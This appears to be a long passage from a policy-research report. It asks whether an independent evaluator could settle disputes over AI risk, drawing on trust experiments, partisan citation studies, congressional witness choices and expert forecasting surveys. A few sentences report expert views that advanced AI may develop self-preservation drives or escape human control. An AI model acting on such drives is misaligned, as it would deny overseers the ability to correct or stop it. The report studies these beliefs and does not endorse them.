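An arbiter of the AI dispute could seldom report that experts agree, because AI experts disagree about the largest risks. It could report something narrower, for instance that five laboratories had run the same test and got the same result. Judging by the evidence from climate and vaccines, people would probably believe that the laboratories agreed, but many would not change their views on regulation.

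### Does it help to be nonpartisan?

People tend to find scientists who keep their politics private more credible than those who post political opinions, and they penalise scientists from the opposing side most. But a source with no party affiliation is not always the most persuasive.

Berinsky (2017), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, studied the false rumour that President Obama's health law would set up "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. Some participants read a correction from a Republican politician, and others read one from a Democrat or the nonpartisan American Medical Association. The Republican's correction worked best, raising the share of people who rejected the rumour by around ten percentage points. Experiments on climate change have also found that Republicans who affirm the science are especially persuasive.

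This is the surprise effect from the formal case for like-minded advisers. By the same logic, an accelerationist who examined a test and confirmed that a model was dangerous might persuade more people than a neutral laboratory would. But such people are hard to find when needed, and their old allies may stop seeing them as allies.

The effect is also less dependable than the theory suggests. In *Values in environmental research*, participants read about a scientist who valued either public health or economic growth, and who concluded that bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, was or was not harmful. In the first experiment, disclosing these values reduced trust in three of four groups when the conclusion matched the values, and in only one of four when it did not. In the second experiment, the pattern nearly disappeared, and trust fell in just one group when the conclusion matched the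 values. A replication attempt found no general loss of trust from disclosing values, though the scientist's conclusion did seem to affect how people saw him.

Accusations of bias have clearer effects. In one US experiment, 2,144 people discussed economic policy with ChatGPT in the winter of 2025–26, some after reading a warning that such systems might be biased. The strongest warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. In other experiments, alleging that a scientist had a conflict of interest reduced belief in a scientific claim about as much as alleging fraud did. An opponent of an AI evaluator may therefore discredit it more easily by asking who funds it than by finding a fault in its tests.

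### Whom people trust about AI

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used a national panel to compare Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. People rated AI scientists lowest, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. But political ideology and choice of media predicted views of AI scientists much less well than views of the other two groups. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, ratings of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more familiar.

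An "AI scientist" in such a survey is presumably someone who builds AI, so low ratings may not apply to people who test it. Low ratings for builders might even help an outside evaluator if the public sees the evaluator as a check on them. If the public doesn't distinguish between the two, the evaluator starts with the builders' bad reputation.

Democrats and Republicans differ on regulating AI, but mostly in degree. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 77% and 53% in the spring. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, and found that neither ideology nor trust in government predicted whether people thought AI needed regulation.

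These results are compatible, because a person who says the government has done too little is also judging whoever is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, most Democrats and independents were doubtful, while Republicans were divided. Trust in an official evaluator such as CAISI would probably also rise and fall with people's opinion of the president, regardless of how good its tests are.

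Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that 23% of Americans trusted Democrats more on AI and 25% trusted Republicans more, while most trusted neither or didn't know. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become strongly polarising. However, Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a study in which beliefs about AI's economic effects already followed political lines in North America. The study suggested that politicians could easily exploit this.

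Most of this evidence also predates the clash between party leaders in September 2026. Partisans often follow their leaders' views, so results may differ in the next round of surveys.

### Approving of tests and accepting their results

Most Americans support independent testing of AI systems. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who wanted each company to (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Respondents could evidently choose more than one tester. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found in June that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

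Republican voters largely agree. In May, 71% of them preferred mandatory testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies and 12% wanted neither, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned that poll, so its wording calls for some caution. Pollsters also describe the testers differently, and the difference matters to people who distrust the government. Gallup asked about independent experts, while the advocacy group AIPI (2026) asked about government experts who test for national security risks.

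People who support testing in general may not accept a result they dislike. The nearest thing to a test of acceptance is a question in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026). It asked 750 Republican voters whether the government should have the authority to delay the release of a new AI system if national security experts had determined that it posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. Of these voters, 81% said yes, 8% said no and the rest were unsure.

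That is strong support for giving the government the power, but the question presupposes that the experts are qualified and that the threat is real. In an actual dispute, people would argue about both. A voter who answered yes could still decide later that an evaluator who failed his favourite company's model was no expert, much as Kahan's participants did with the professor. An alarming result would fit the views of a voter who already fears AI, but he might not believe an evaluator who found a model safe.

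Support looks weaker when people are asked about a specific dispute. Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to judge whether a particular model was safe, the US government or Anthropic, which developed it. About 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. These figures differ from the 89% support for independent review partly because the reported results on that question included only support and opposition. But most people also seem to have no settled view about who should judge AI systems.

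This leaves room for a new evaluator to earn a reputation, though few people may notice. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* notes that Americans often fail to recognise even the National Institutes of Health or the National Science Foundation. CAISI and METR are surely less well known. Many voters would first hear of either from a politician praising or attacking it.

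### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same finding about an AI system under the names of different evaluators. The closest American experiment is in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta. They gave 2,142 people a positive or negative message about AI's effect on the environment and credited it to either a scientist or a journalist. The messenger made almost no difference. On a scale from −100 to 100, positive messages raised people's view of that effect by 20.4 points when credited to a scientist and 20.7 when credited to a journalist. Negative messages lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively.

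Sources may still matter. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions rested on much the same authority. A label should matter most when people suspect the source of taking sides. Participants had little reason to suspect that here, since neither messenger was aligned with a side and few participants probably had firm opinions about AI's energy use.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment that compared a wider range of sources. It showed 635 adults a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. The six sources and two types of risk made 12 versions, so only about 53 people saw each one. The experiment did not include rival evaluators with the same test result.

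A better experiment would use real tests that two evaluators had both run with the same result, so that researchers could truthfully credit the result to either evaluator. One might be a government office and the other a nonprofit with donors worried about extinction. Half the participants would read about a test that a model failed and half about one that a model passed. Before reading, participants would say how dangerous they thought such models were, how honest they thought each evaluator was, and how likely each result would be if the models were dangerous and if they were not.

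Participants would then say whether the result was accurate, whether the evaluator was an expert, how dangerous such models are, and what the government should do. Asking only about expertise would repeat the ambiguity in Kahan's experiment. Using the earlier answers, researchers could calculate how much each person's views should have changed and compare that with how much they did. They could also see whether people who accepted an unwelcome result also changed their minds about policy.

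The sample would have to be large. Suppose answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, and changing the evaluator moves Democrats five points more than Republicans. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 1,130 people in each group. Two evaluators, two results and two parties make eight groups, or about 9,000 people. This is feasible, since Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed more. Recruiting enough committed accelerationists and safetyists would be harder, and the proposal for an arbiter depends more on them than on the average voter.

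## What policymakers cite and whom they call to testify

Legislators choose real experts, whereas the people in Kahan's study judged a fictional professor and had nothing to decide. Legislators' choices are on record because committee reports and think-tank papers have footnotes and committees publish the names of their witnesses. Political scientists have counted both the citations and the witnesses in the United States. Their counts are good evidence about the two parties in general, but they barely cover AI.

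### Which research each party cites

Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 reports and hearing records from US congressional committees and in 191,118 publications from 121 US think tanks that lean clearly left or right. They assigned each committee document to the party that controlled the committee.

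Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science 196 more times, on average, in the following two-year Congress. The gap was wider among think tanks, where documents from the left were more than five times as likely to cite any research as those from the right.

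The two sides also cited mostly different papers, with only 5 to 6% cited by both. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) pooled the committees' and think tanks' 424,199 references to 191,244 papers and found that both sides had cited 6.7% of the papers. Shared papers were relatively common in research on taxes, markets and health-care costs, and scarce in research on climate, race and gender. In Northwestern's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare*, Furnas suggests that both parties try to get tax policy right, though with different goals, and so cite some of the same economists.

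Trust may explain part of the split. Furnas, LaPira and Wang also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and political journalists. Among them, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partially trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, while 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans trusted them completely. On public policy, 61% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called the National Academies, which advise the government on science, "very trustworthy". An AI evaluator housed there would have excellent credentials but would start with a partisan reputation.

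### How much overlap chance would produce

The overlap is only 5% partly because a paper cited once cannot have citations from both sides. Papers in these data average about 2.2 citations, but most have only one. Among papers that committees cited at least twice, the overlap was 31%. Together with the overlap of 5 or 6% among all papers, this implies that committees cited roughly four in five papers only once.

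Suppose that party makes no difference to who cites what, and that one side supplies a share *s* of all citations. A paper with *n* citations then has citations from both sides with probability

1 − *s*<sup>*n*</sup> − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Half of the papers with two citations would be cited by both sides by chance if the sides cite equally often, but only 32% would be if one side supplies 80% of the citations.

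To make this kind of comparison, the researchers in both studies shuffled the party labels on the real citations, keeping the number of citations for each party and each paper the same, and counted how many papers both parties would then have cited.

| Papers | Both sides cited | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, all papers | 5–6% | 12–13% |
| 2025 study, committees, two or more citations | 31.1% | 58.7% |
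| 2025 study, think tanks, two or more citations | 20.5% | 50.6% |
| 2026 study, pooled | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| 2026 study, committees | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| 2026 study, think tanks | 7.4% | 15.6% |

The parties therefore share about half as many papers as they would if party made no difference, which is a real gap but a much smaller one than "5%" suggests. For committees, the 2026 figures are closer to chance than the 2025 ones, and the later article does not explain why. The result for think tanks is more consistent.

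In the 2025 study, the overlap among committees matched chance only for papers with at least 14 citations. This is not very reassuring, because even if one side supplied 80% of the citations, 96% of papers with 14 citations would have at least one from each side by chance alone.

Shuffling labels probably exaggerates the role of party somewhat. An analyst who cites a favourite paper in five reports adds five citations from the same side, but she chose the paper only once. In Congress, the parties also control committees at different times, so if a paper appeared just after one party lost control, that party could not cite it for years. Timing cannot explain the think-tank result, since think tanks on both sides publish continuously.

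Assigning whole documents to the party in control causes an error in the other direction. Hearing records include statements by witnesses the minority invited, so a paper cited by a Republican's witness can count as Democratic. This would hide some of the difference between the parties.

### Different studies and contradictory studies

The parties work on different subjects, which could explain why they cite different papers. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, for example, cited more research on abortion and e-cigarettes under Democratic control and more on opioids and the cost of health insurance under Republican control. To account for this, Furnas and colleagues matched documents with nearly identical titles. The overlap in citations was still far below chance, and pairs from opposite sides cited less similar research than pairs from the same side.

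One matched pair of documents concerned the minimum wage. The left-leaning Urban Institute cited papers on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited papers almost entirely on how it affects employment and labour supply. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents.

Both bodies of research could be correct. A higher minimum wage might reduce inequality and also put some people out of work, and someone who accepted both findings would still have to decide which mattered more. The two think tanks resemble the senators who agree on the facts but consult opposite advisers. If a neutral laboratory confirmed all 62 papers, the think tanks would still disagree, although each might feel pressure to mention the other's evidence.

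Furnas and Wang caution that two sides may cite the same paper and disagree about it. Sides that cite different papers may also be relying on the same conclusion. An arbiter is most useful when the sides cite conflicting answers to one question, but none of these studies counted how often that happens. The low overlap therefore supports the claim that each side has its own sources, but it is weak evidence about how many of their disputes are factual.

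In computer science, the overlap was 20 to 25% of the level expected by chance, among the lowest of any field. But the documents end in 2021, before ChatGPT and before most politicians had a position on AI, so this finding does not apply directly to AI either.

Research also reaches committees slowly. The research they cited was about eight years old on average, and papers that both parties cited tended to be older than those that only one cited. None of the models in dispute at the 2026 hearings existed eight years earlier. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) examined over 18 million publications from 2010 to 2019 and found that policy documents had cited only 3.9% of them. An AI evaluator that waits for both parties to find its papers will be describing obsolete systems by then, so it would need to brief committees directly.

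### Friendly think tanks

Legislators rarely read scientific papers and often rely on think tanks to interpret them. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, found that congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. The pattern was clearest in the House. Of these citation results, this comes closest to direct evidence that each party consults its own experts, because think tanks, unlike most scientific papers, have a known outlook.

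Think tanks also favour their own side. Those on the left cited one another about ten times as often as they cited the right, while those on the right cited one another a little more than twice as often as they cited the left. Kim and colleagues conclude that the left is more insular, but the left may also publish more that is worth citing. If it offers 2.2 times as many citable documents as the right, and each side is 4.5 times as likely to cite a friendly document as an unfriendly one, the left's ratio would be about ten (2.2 × 4.5) and the right's about two (4.5 / 2.2), even though both sides favour their own equally. It is harder to explain in this way why the left's share of citations to its own side rose over two decades while the right's showed no clear trend.

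The study also found that think tanks on each side cited their own side less when the citing and cited documents both drew on scientific research. They turned to less ideological organisations, such as RAND and the National Bureau of Economic Research, rather than to their opponents. The pattern held when the researchers compared citations from the same think tank and controlled for subject. They could not tell whether using science brings the sides together or whether people use more of it on questions that divide them less. Either way, the finding is somewhat encouraging for a would-be arbiter, because it shows that partisans sometimes rely on a source outside both camps. The 2025 study could not have detected this because it left such organisations out.

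### How committees choose witnesses

The chair of a congressional committee has the final say over most of its witnesses. Since 1970, the minority party has also had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. A hearing with experts from both sides of a dispute may therefore reflect each party's partisan choice of witnesses rather than an effort to be balanced.

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) covers 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorts their 755,540 witnesses into 18 types by employer. Government officials were the largest group, at 25%. People from think tanks and universities made up about 8%, and people from corporations about 9%.

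Their main tests concern House hearings on legislation, and they found partisan motives in three places:

- **The stage of a bill.** Committees called more officials and researchers when they were exploring a subject. Once they had a specific bill to promote, they called more people from unions, trade associations and membership groups.
- **Who holds the White House.** When the House majority and the president belonged to different parties, officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and researchers' share rose by about two. The drop in officials appeared on subjects the president emphasised and hardly at all on others.
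- **Cuts to Congress's own expertise.** In 1995 a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on technical questions. In the two House committees that had used it most, researchers' share of witnesses then fell by at least 24%.

Ban and colleagues suggest that those two committees couldn't replace the lost advice by calling more outside experts, because Congress had cut committee staff at the same time and finding good technical witnesses takes work. If so, a neutral technical office can both inform legislators and help them find and use other experts.

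Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), while Trump remains president. As a rough forecast, if the pattern in the second result still holds, House committees drafting AI laws will call slightly fewer officials, including people from CAISI, and slightly more academics. CAISI's findings could then lose some of their audience even if the quality of its tests stays the same.

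However, Ban and her colleagues did not record witnesses' ideology, because they could not measure it reliably for so many people. If a Democratic chair called a professor who expected AI to cause a catastrophe and a Republican chair called one who thought this absurd, the two hearings would look identical in the data. They found that Democratic majorities called more union witnesses and fewer from trade associations, but the share of researchers did not depend on which party was in control. Their work shows that partisan motives affect what kinds of people testify, but it does not test whether each party picks the individuals who agree with it.

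Their book, *Hearings on the Hill*, adds that witnesses give less analytical testimony, meaning fewer statements that evidence could prove wrong, as a committee's members grow further apart ideologically. So evaluators may have the least chance to present technical evidence to the committees that most need an arbiter.

### Who has testified about AI

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Democratic-controlled Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach argues that technology companies dominated the hearings, and that senators adopted the companies' view of AI as hugely beneficial, inevitable and vital to American leadership.

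The technology industry's share of the witnesses ranges from 38% to 62%, depending on who is counted. Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses. By the appendix's categories, eight of the 21 belonged only to the technology industry. The count rises to eleven if it includes people with a second affiliation, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and to thirteen if it also includes former employees.

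A witness's employer is also a poor guide to their position in the AI dispute. Amodei of Anthropic and William Dally of Nvidia both count as industry, yet by September 2026 Amodei wanted AI development to slow down and Dally's chief executive did not. Bengio and another witness, Stuart Russell, had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing where they testified, said there that he didn't think a pause would happen, so he heard from experts who disagreed with him on at least that point. Leach does not record which party invited whom, so the study is much better evidence about companies' access to senators than about either party's choice of experts.

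Two hearings from 2026 show how much the choice of witnesses depends on the chair. On March 3 Ted Budd, a Republican, chaired one called "Less Hype, More Help". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* promised witnesses who would "highlight real-world AI success stories". Three came from companies (Rad AI, Siemens and Agility Robotics), and the fourth was Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes Muro as pushing back against the optimism, but he was complaining that the government had spent too little on AI research. Nobody on the panel came from an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

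Budd, the chairman, seems to have called witnesses who would support his case, though he may not have chosen them alone. In his opening statement, he thanked the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Tammy Baldwin, for helping to put the hearing together. A hearing about the benefits of AI would also naturally feature people who sell it.

On September 30 another Republican, Josh Hawley, chaired a hearing of the Senate's disaster management subcommittee where Kokotajlo was one of the witnesses. According to his published text, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he told the senators that AI companies had about an even chance of automating their own research by the end of 2028. Budd and Hawley are both Republican senators, but their witnesses had almost opposite messages. If each consulted experts from his own camp, the camps did not follow party lines. A study that compared only Republicans with Democrats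 would average the two hearings and might miss this difference.

The date of a hearing may matter as much as who chairs it, because the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation came between these two hearings. In Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the full committee above Budd's subcommittee, says of the danger from AI, "This is scary stuff." His views in September would have been hard to predict from the witnesses called in March.

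At other meetings, opposing experts appeared together or lawmakers from both sides questioned one panel. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House discussion in April at which both parties questioned the same executives and academics. Republican Eli Crane asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) reports that Coxon, Kokotajlo and a former Google DeepMind researcher warned about AI at a hearing where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also testified under oath.

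Some of the most important advice may never appear in a hearing record. Sanders arranged a private briefing on September 16 for senators of both parties, with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026) reported the plan beforehand in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Although the briefing was meant for both parties, the panel was not balanced, since all three speakers were there to explain the dangers.

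### What a proper count would include

Strong evidence shows that the American parties drew on different research and on friendly think tanks, at least until 2021, but the evidence that the camps in the AI dispute do the same is weak. It consists mostly of a few hearings, which support different conclusions, and it is rarely clear who invited whom. The claim is still plausible, because politicians would need a reason to treat AI differently from climate change or the minimum wage. One reason might be that many have not yet chosen a side.

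A proper study would cover every congressional hearing on AI since 2023 and find out from committee staff which party's members requested each witness. It would classify witnesses by what they had said before the invitation on specific questions, such as whether AI could escape human control within ten years. The people classifying them should not know who invited whom. Legislators would need to be classified in the same way, by their own earlier statements instead of their party, because sorting by party would put Budd and Hawley on the same side.

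The researchers could then compare each legislator's witnesses with other people who were available to testify on that subject at that time. This comparison would serve the same purpose as the shuffled labels in the citation studies. If 70% of all qualified witnesses on cyberattacks were alarmed about AI, a sceptical chair who called mostly alarmed witnesses would not be showing a preference for them.

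Six hearings are too few to test whether legislators tend to invite witnesses who share their level of alarm. If 50% of the witnesses invited by alarmed legislators were alarmed, compared with 30% of those invited by unworried legislators, researchers would need at least 90 witnesses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With as many witnesses per hearing as in Leach's hearings, that would take about 50 hearings, and more if members choose each panel as a set.

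The study should also record how legislators use testimony. If unworried members quote an alarmed witness's test results and accept them, they are consulting the other side's expert, regardless of who invited the witness. For each technical claim, coders could note whether another witness or a cited document contradicts it, and whether a test could settle the disagreement. This would show how many disputes in Congress an evaluator could help with, which the citation studies do not measure.

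Private briefings are harder to count, but researchers could ask legislators' staff whom they phoned before a vote. Researchers should start before January 2027 to compare the same committees under each party. Because AI will also change during that time, they would need to check whether committees that stay under similar leadership change their witnesses too.

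## Surveys and forecasts of AI experts

Surveys reach far more AI experts than the small, hand-picked sample who appear as committee witnesses. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. For its December 2024 round, the group emailed 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 replies. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

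If two researchers had started with the same estimate and ended at 1% and 25%, the second would need to have seen extra evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 33. People who publish at the same conferences see much the same evidence, so most of the gap probably comes from different starting beliefs or readings of that evidence.

In 2016 the researchers' median forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2061. In the next three rounds that date moved to 2059, 2047 and 2042. But only about 10% of those invited replied, and the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the conferences it draws from. The median also doesn't show whether individual forecasts are getting closer together.

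### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement about existential risk from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. The respondents rated how well they knew eight technical concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements, which Field drew from interviews with AI experts.

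The answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans could always switch off a misbehaving AI. People in the other cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters are loose, and many people fit neither neatly. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

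Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Field infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

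The correlation can't establish that, or show who is right. People who know what a trine is (a particular angle between two planets) probably believe in astrology more than people who don't, because people study subjects they find convincing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University similarly suggested to Fortune (2025) that people who are optimistic about current AI techniques are more likely to join AI companies. A sceptic could also reverse Field's argument, since the most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

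The correlation is also weak, with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers, and much of it may come from a few people. The safety researchers' nine average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. If those seven scored 2.5 points above everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, they could produce a correlation of about −0.2 by themselves, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

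Teaching people the arguments would be a better test of Field's explanation, and Field tried this on a small scale. Each participant read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions changed little, and the changes were not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per passage, so Field could have missed a moderate effect, and a few minutes of reading teaches people little. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if somebody explained the concepts to them.

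### A tournament with answers

Dated forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, unlike most survey opinions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related risks. They earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

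By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how probable each group had thought four AI results that then happened:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
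| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But they are not independent, because all four reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. The true ratio lies between that of a single question and 65, a wide range that favours the experts throughout.

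Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, because the experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but faster progress came only in AI. Their better record on AI may reflect real insight, or a habit of optimism about one's own field that happened to be justified in AI.

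Individual forecasters of both kinds did no better than two mechanical rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". But the median of all the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. A legislator would therefore have done better to pool many experts' forecasts than to choose one expert she trusted.

### From forecasts of progress to forecasts of danger

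The institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. The participants most worried about extinction were about as accurate about the near future as the others, so short-run accuracy gave an outsider little reason to trust either group more about extinction.

The tournament's results are weak evidence that accuracy and risk beliefs are unrelated, because the questions covered at most three years and many were about rare events that didn't happen, on which almost anyone can score well. More fundamentally, a forecast of danger combines at least two judgements, how fast AI will progress and how dangerous fast progress would be, and the tournament's AI results tested only the first.

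In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress was slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. A catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of the people alive would die within five years.

In a simplified case where progress is either slow or rapid, someone who accepts those two figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance would estimate the overall risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If new benchmark results persuaded her that the chance was 80%, her estimate would rise to 8.4%. Even going from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would multiply her estimate only by five. In the adversarial collaboration that followed the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute recorded estimates of 20% from the concerned side and 0.12%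 from the sceptical side, a ratio of about 170. The collaboration defined catastrophe differently, but disagreement about the speed of progress is unlikely to explain most of a gap that large.

The median expert put the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would be 99.92% likely at the lower risk and 99% likely at the higher one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so a safe outcome would barely help show which level of risk was correct. Stronger evidence would have to come from tests of AI behaviour and records of smaller incidents.

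### Whether the groups have drawn together

Researchers have to ask the same people the same question more than once to see whether experts converge. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute launched in June 2025, allows this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change the world only gradually, co-wrote the paper, while Open Philanthropy, a large backer of work on catastrophic AI risk, provided part of the funding.

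In the first three waves, forecasts barely differed between types of expert, such as economists and computer scientists, but they differed a great deal between individuals. Disagreement between people accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. For instance, a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave a chance below 30%. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, and OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

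The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and repeated a question from the summer before. Panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average forecasts of people who answered both times:

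| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters, experts and the public all moved up, but by different amounts. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, narrowing the gap between them by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The public hardly moved, so its distance from the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Superforecasters have been more sceptical than the experts, so their shift is some of the best evidence that informed sceptics respond to events. The public's small shift suggests that agreement among experts may not spread to voters by itself.

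Among the panelists, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Because large moves went in both directions, some individuals may have drifted further apart even though the group means converged. One sign of agreement among the experts is that the share whose single most likely answer was level 8 rose from 38% to 53%.

People can expect AI to matter more without fearing it more. Among experts, 57.5% expected AI's overall effect in the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public.

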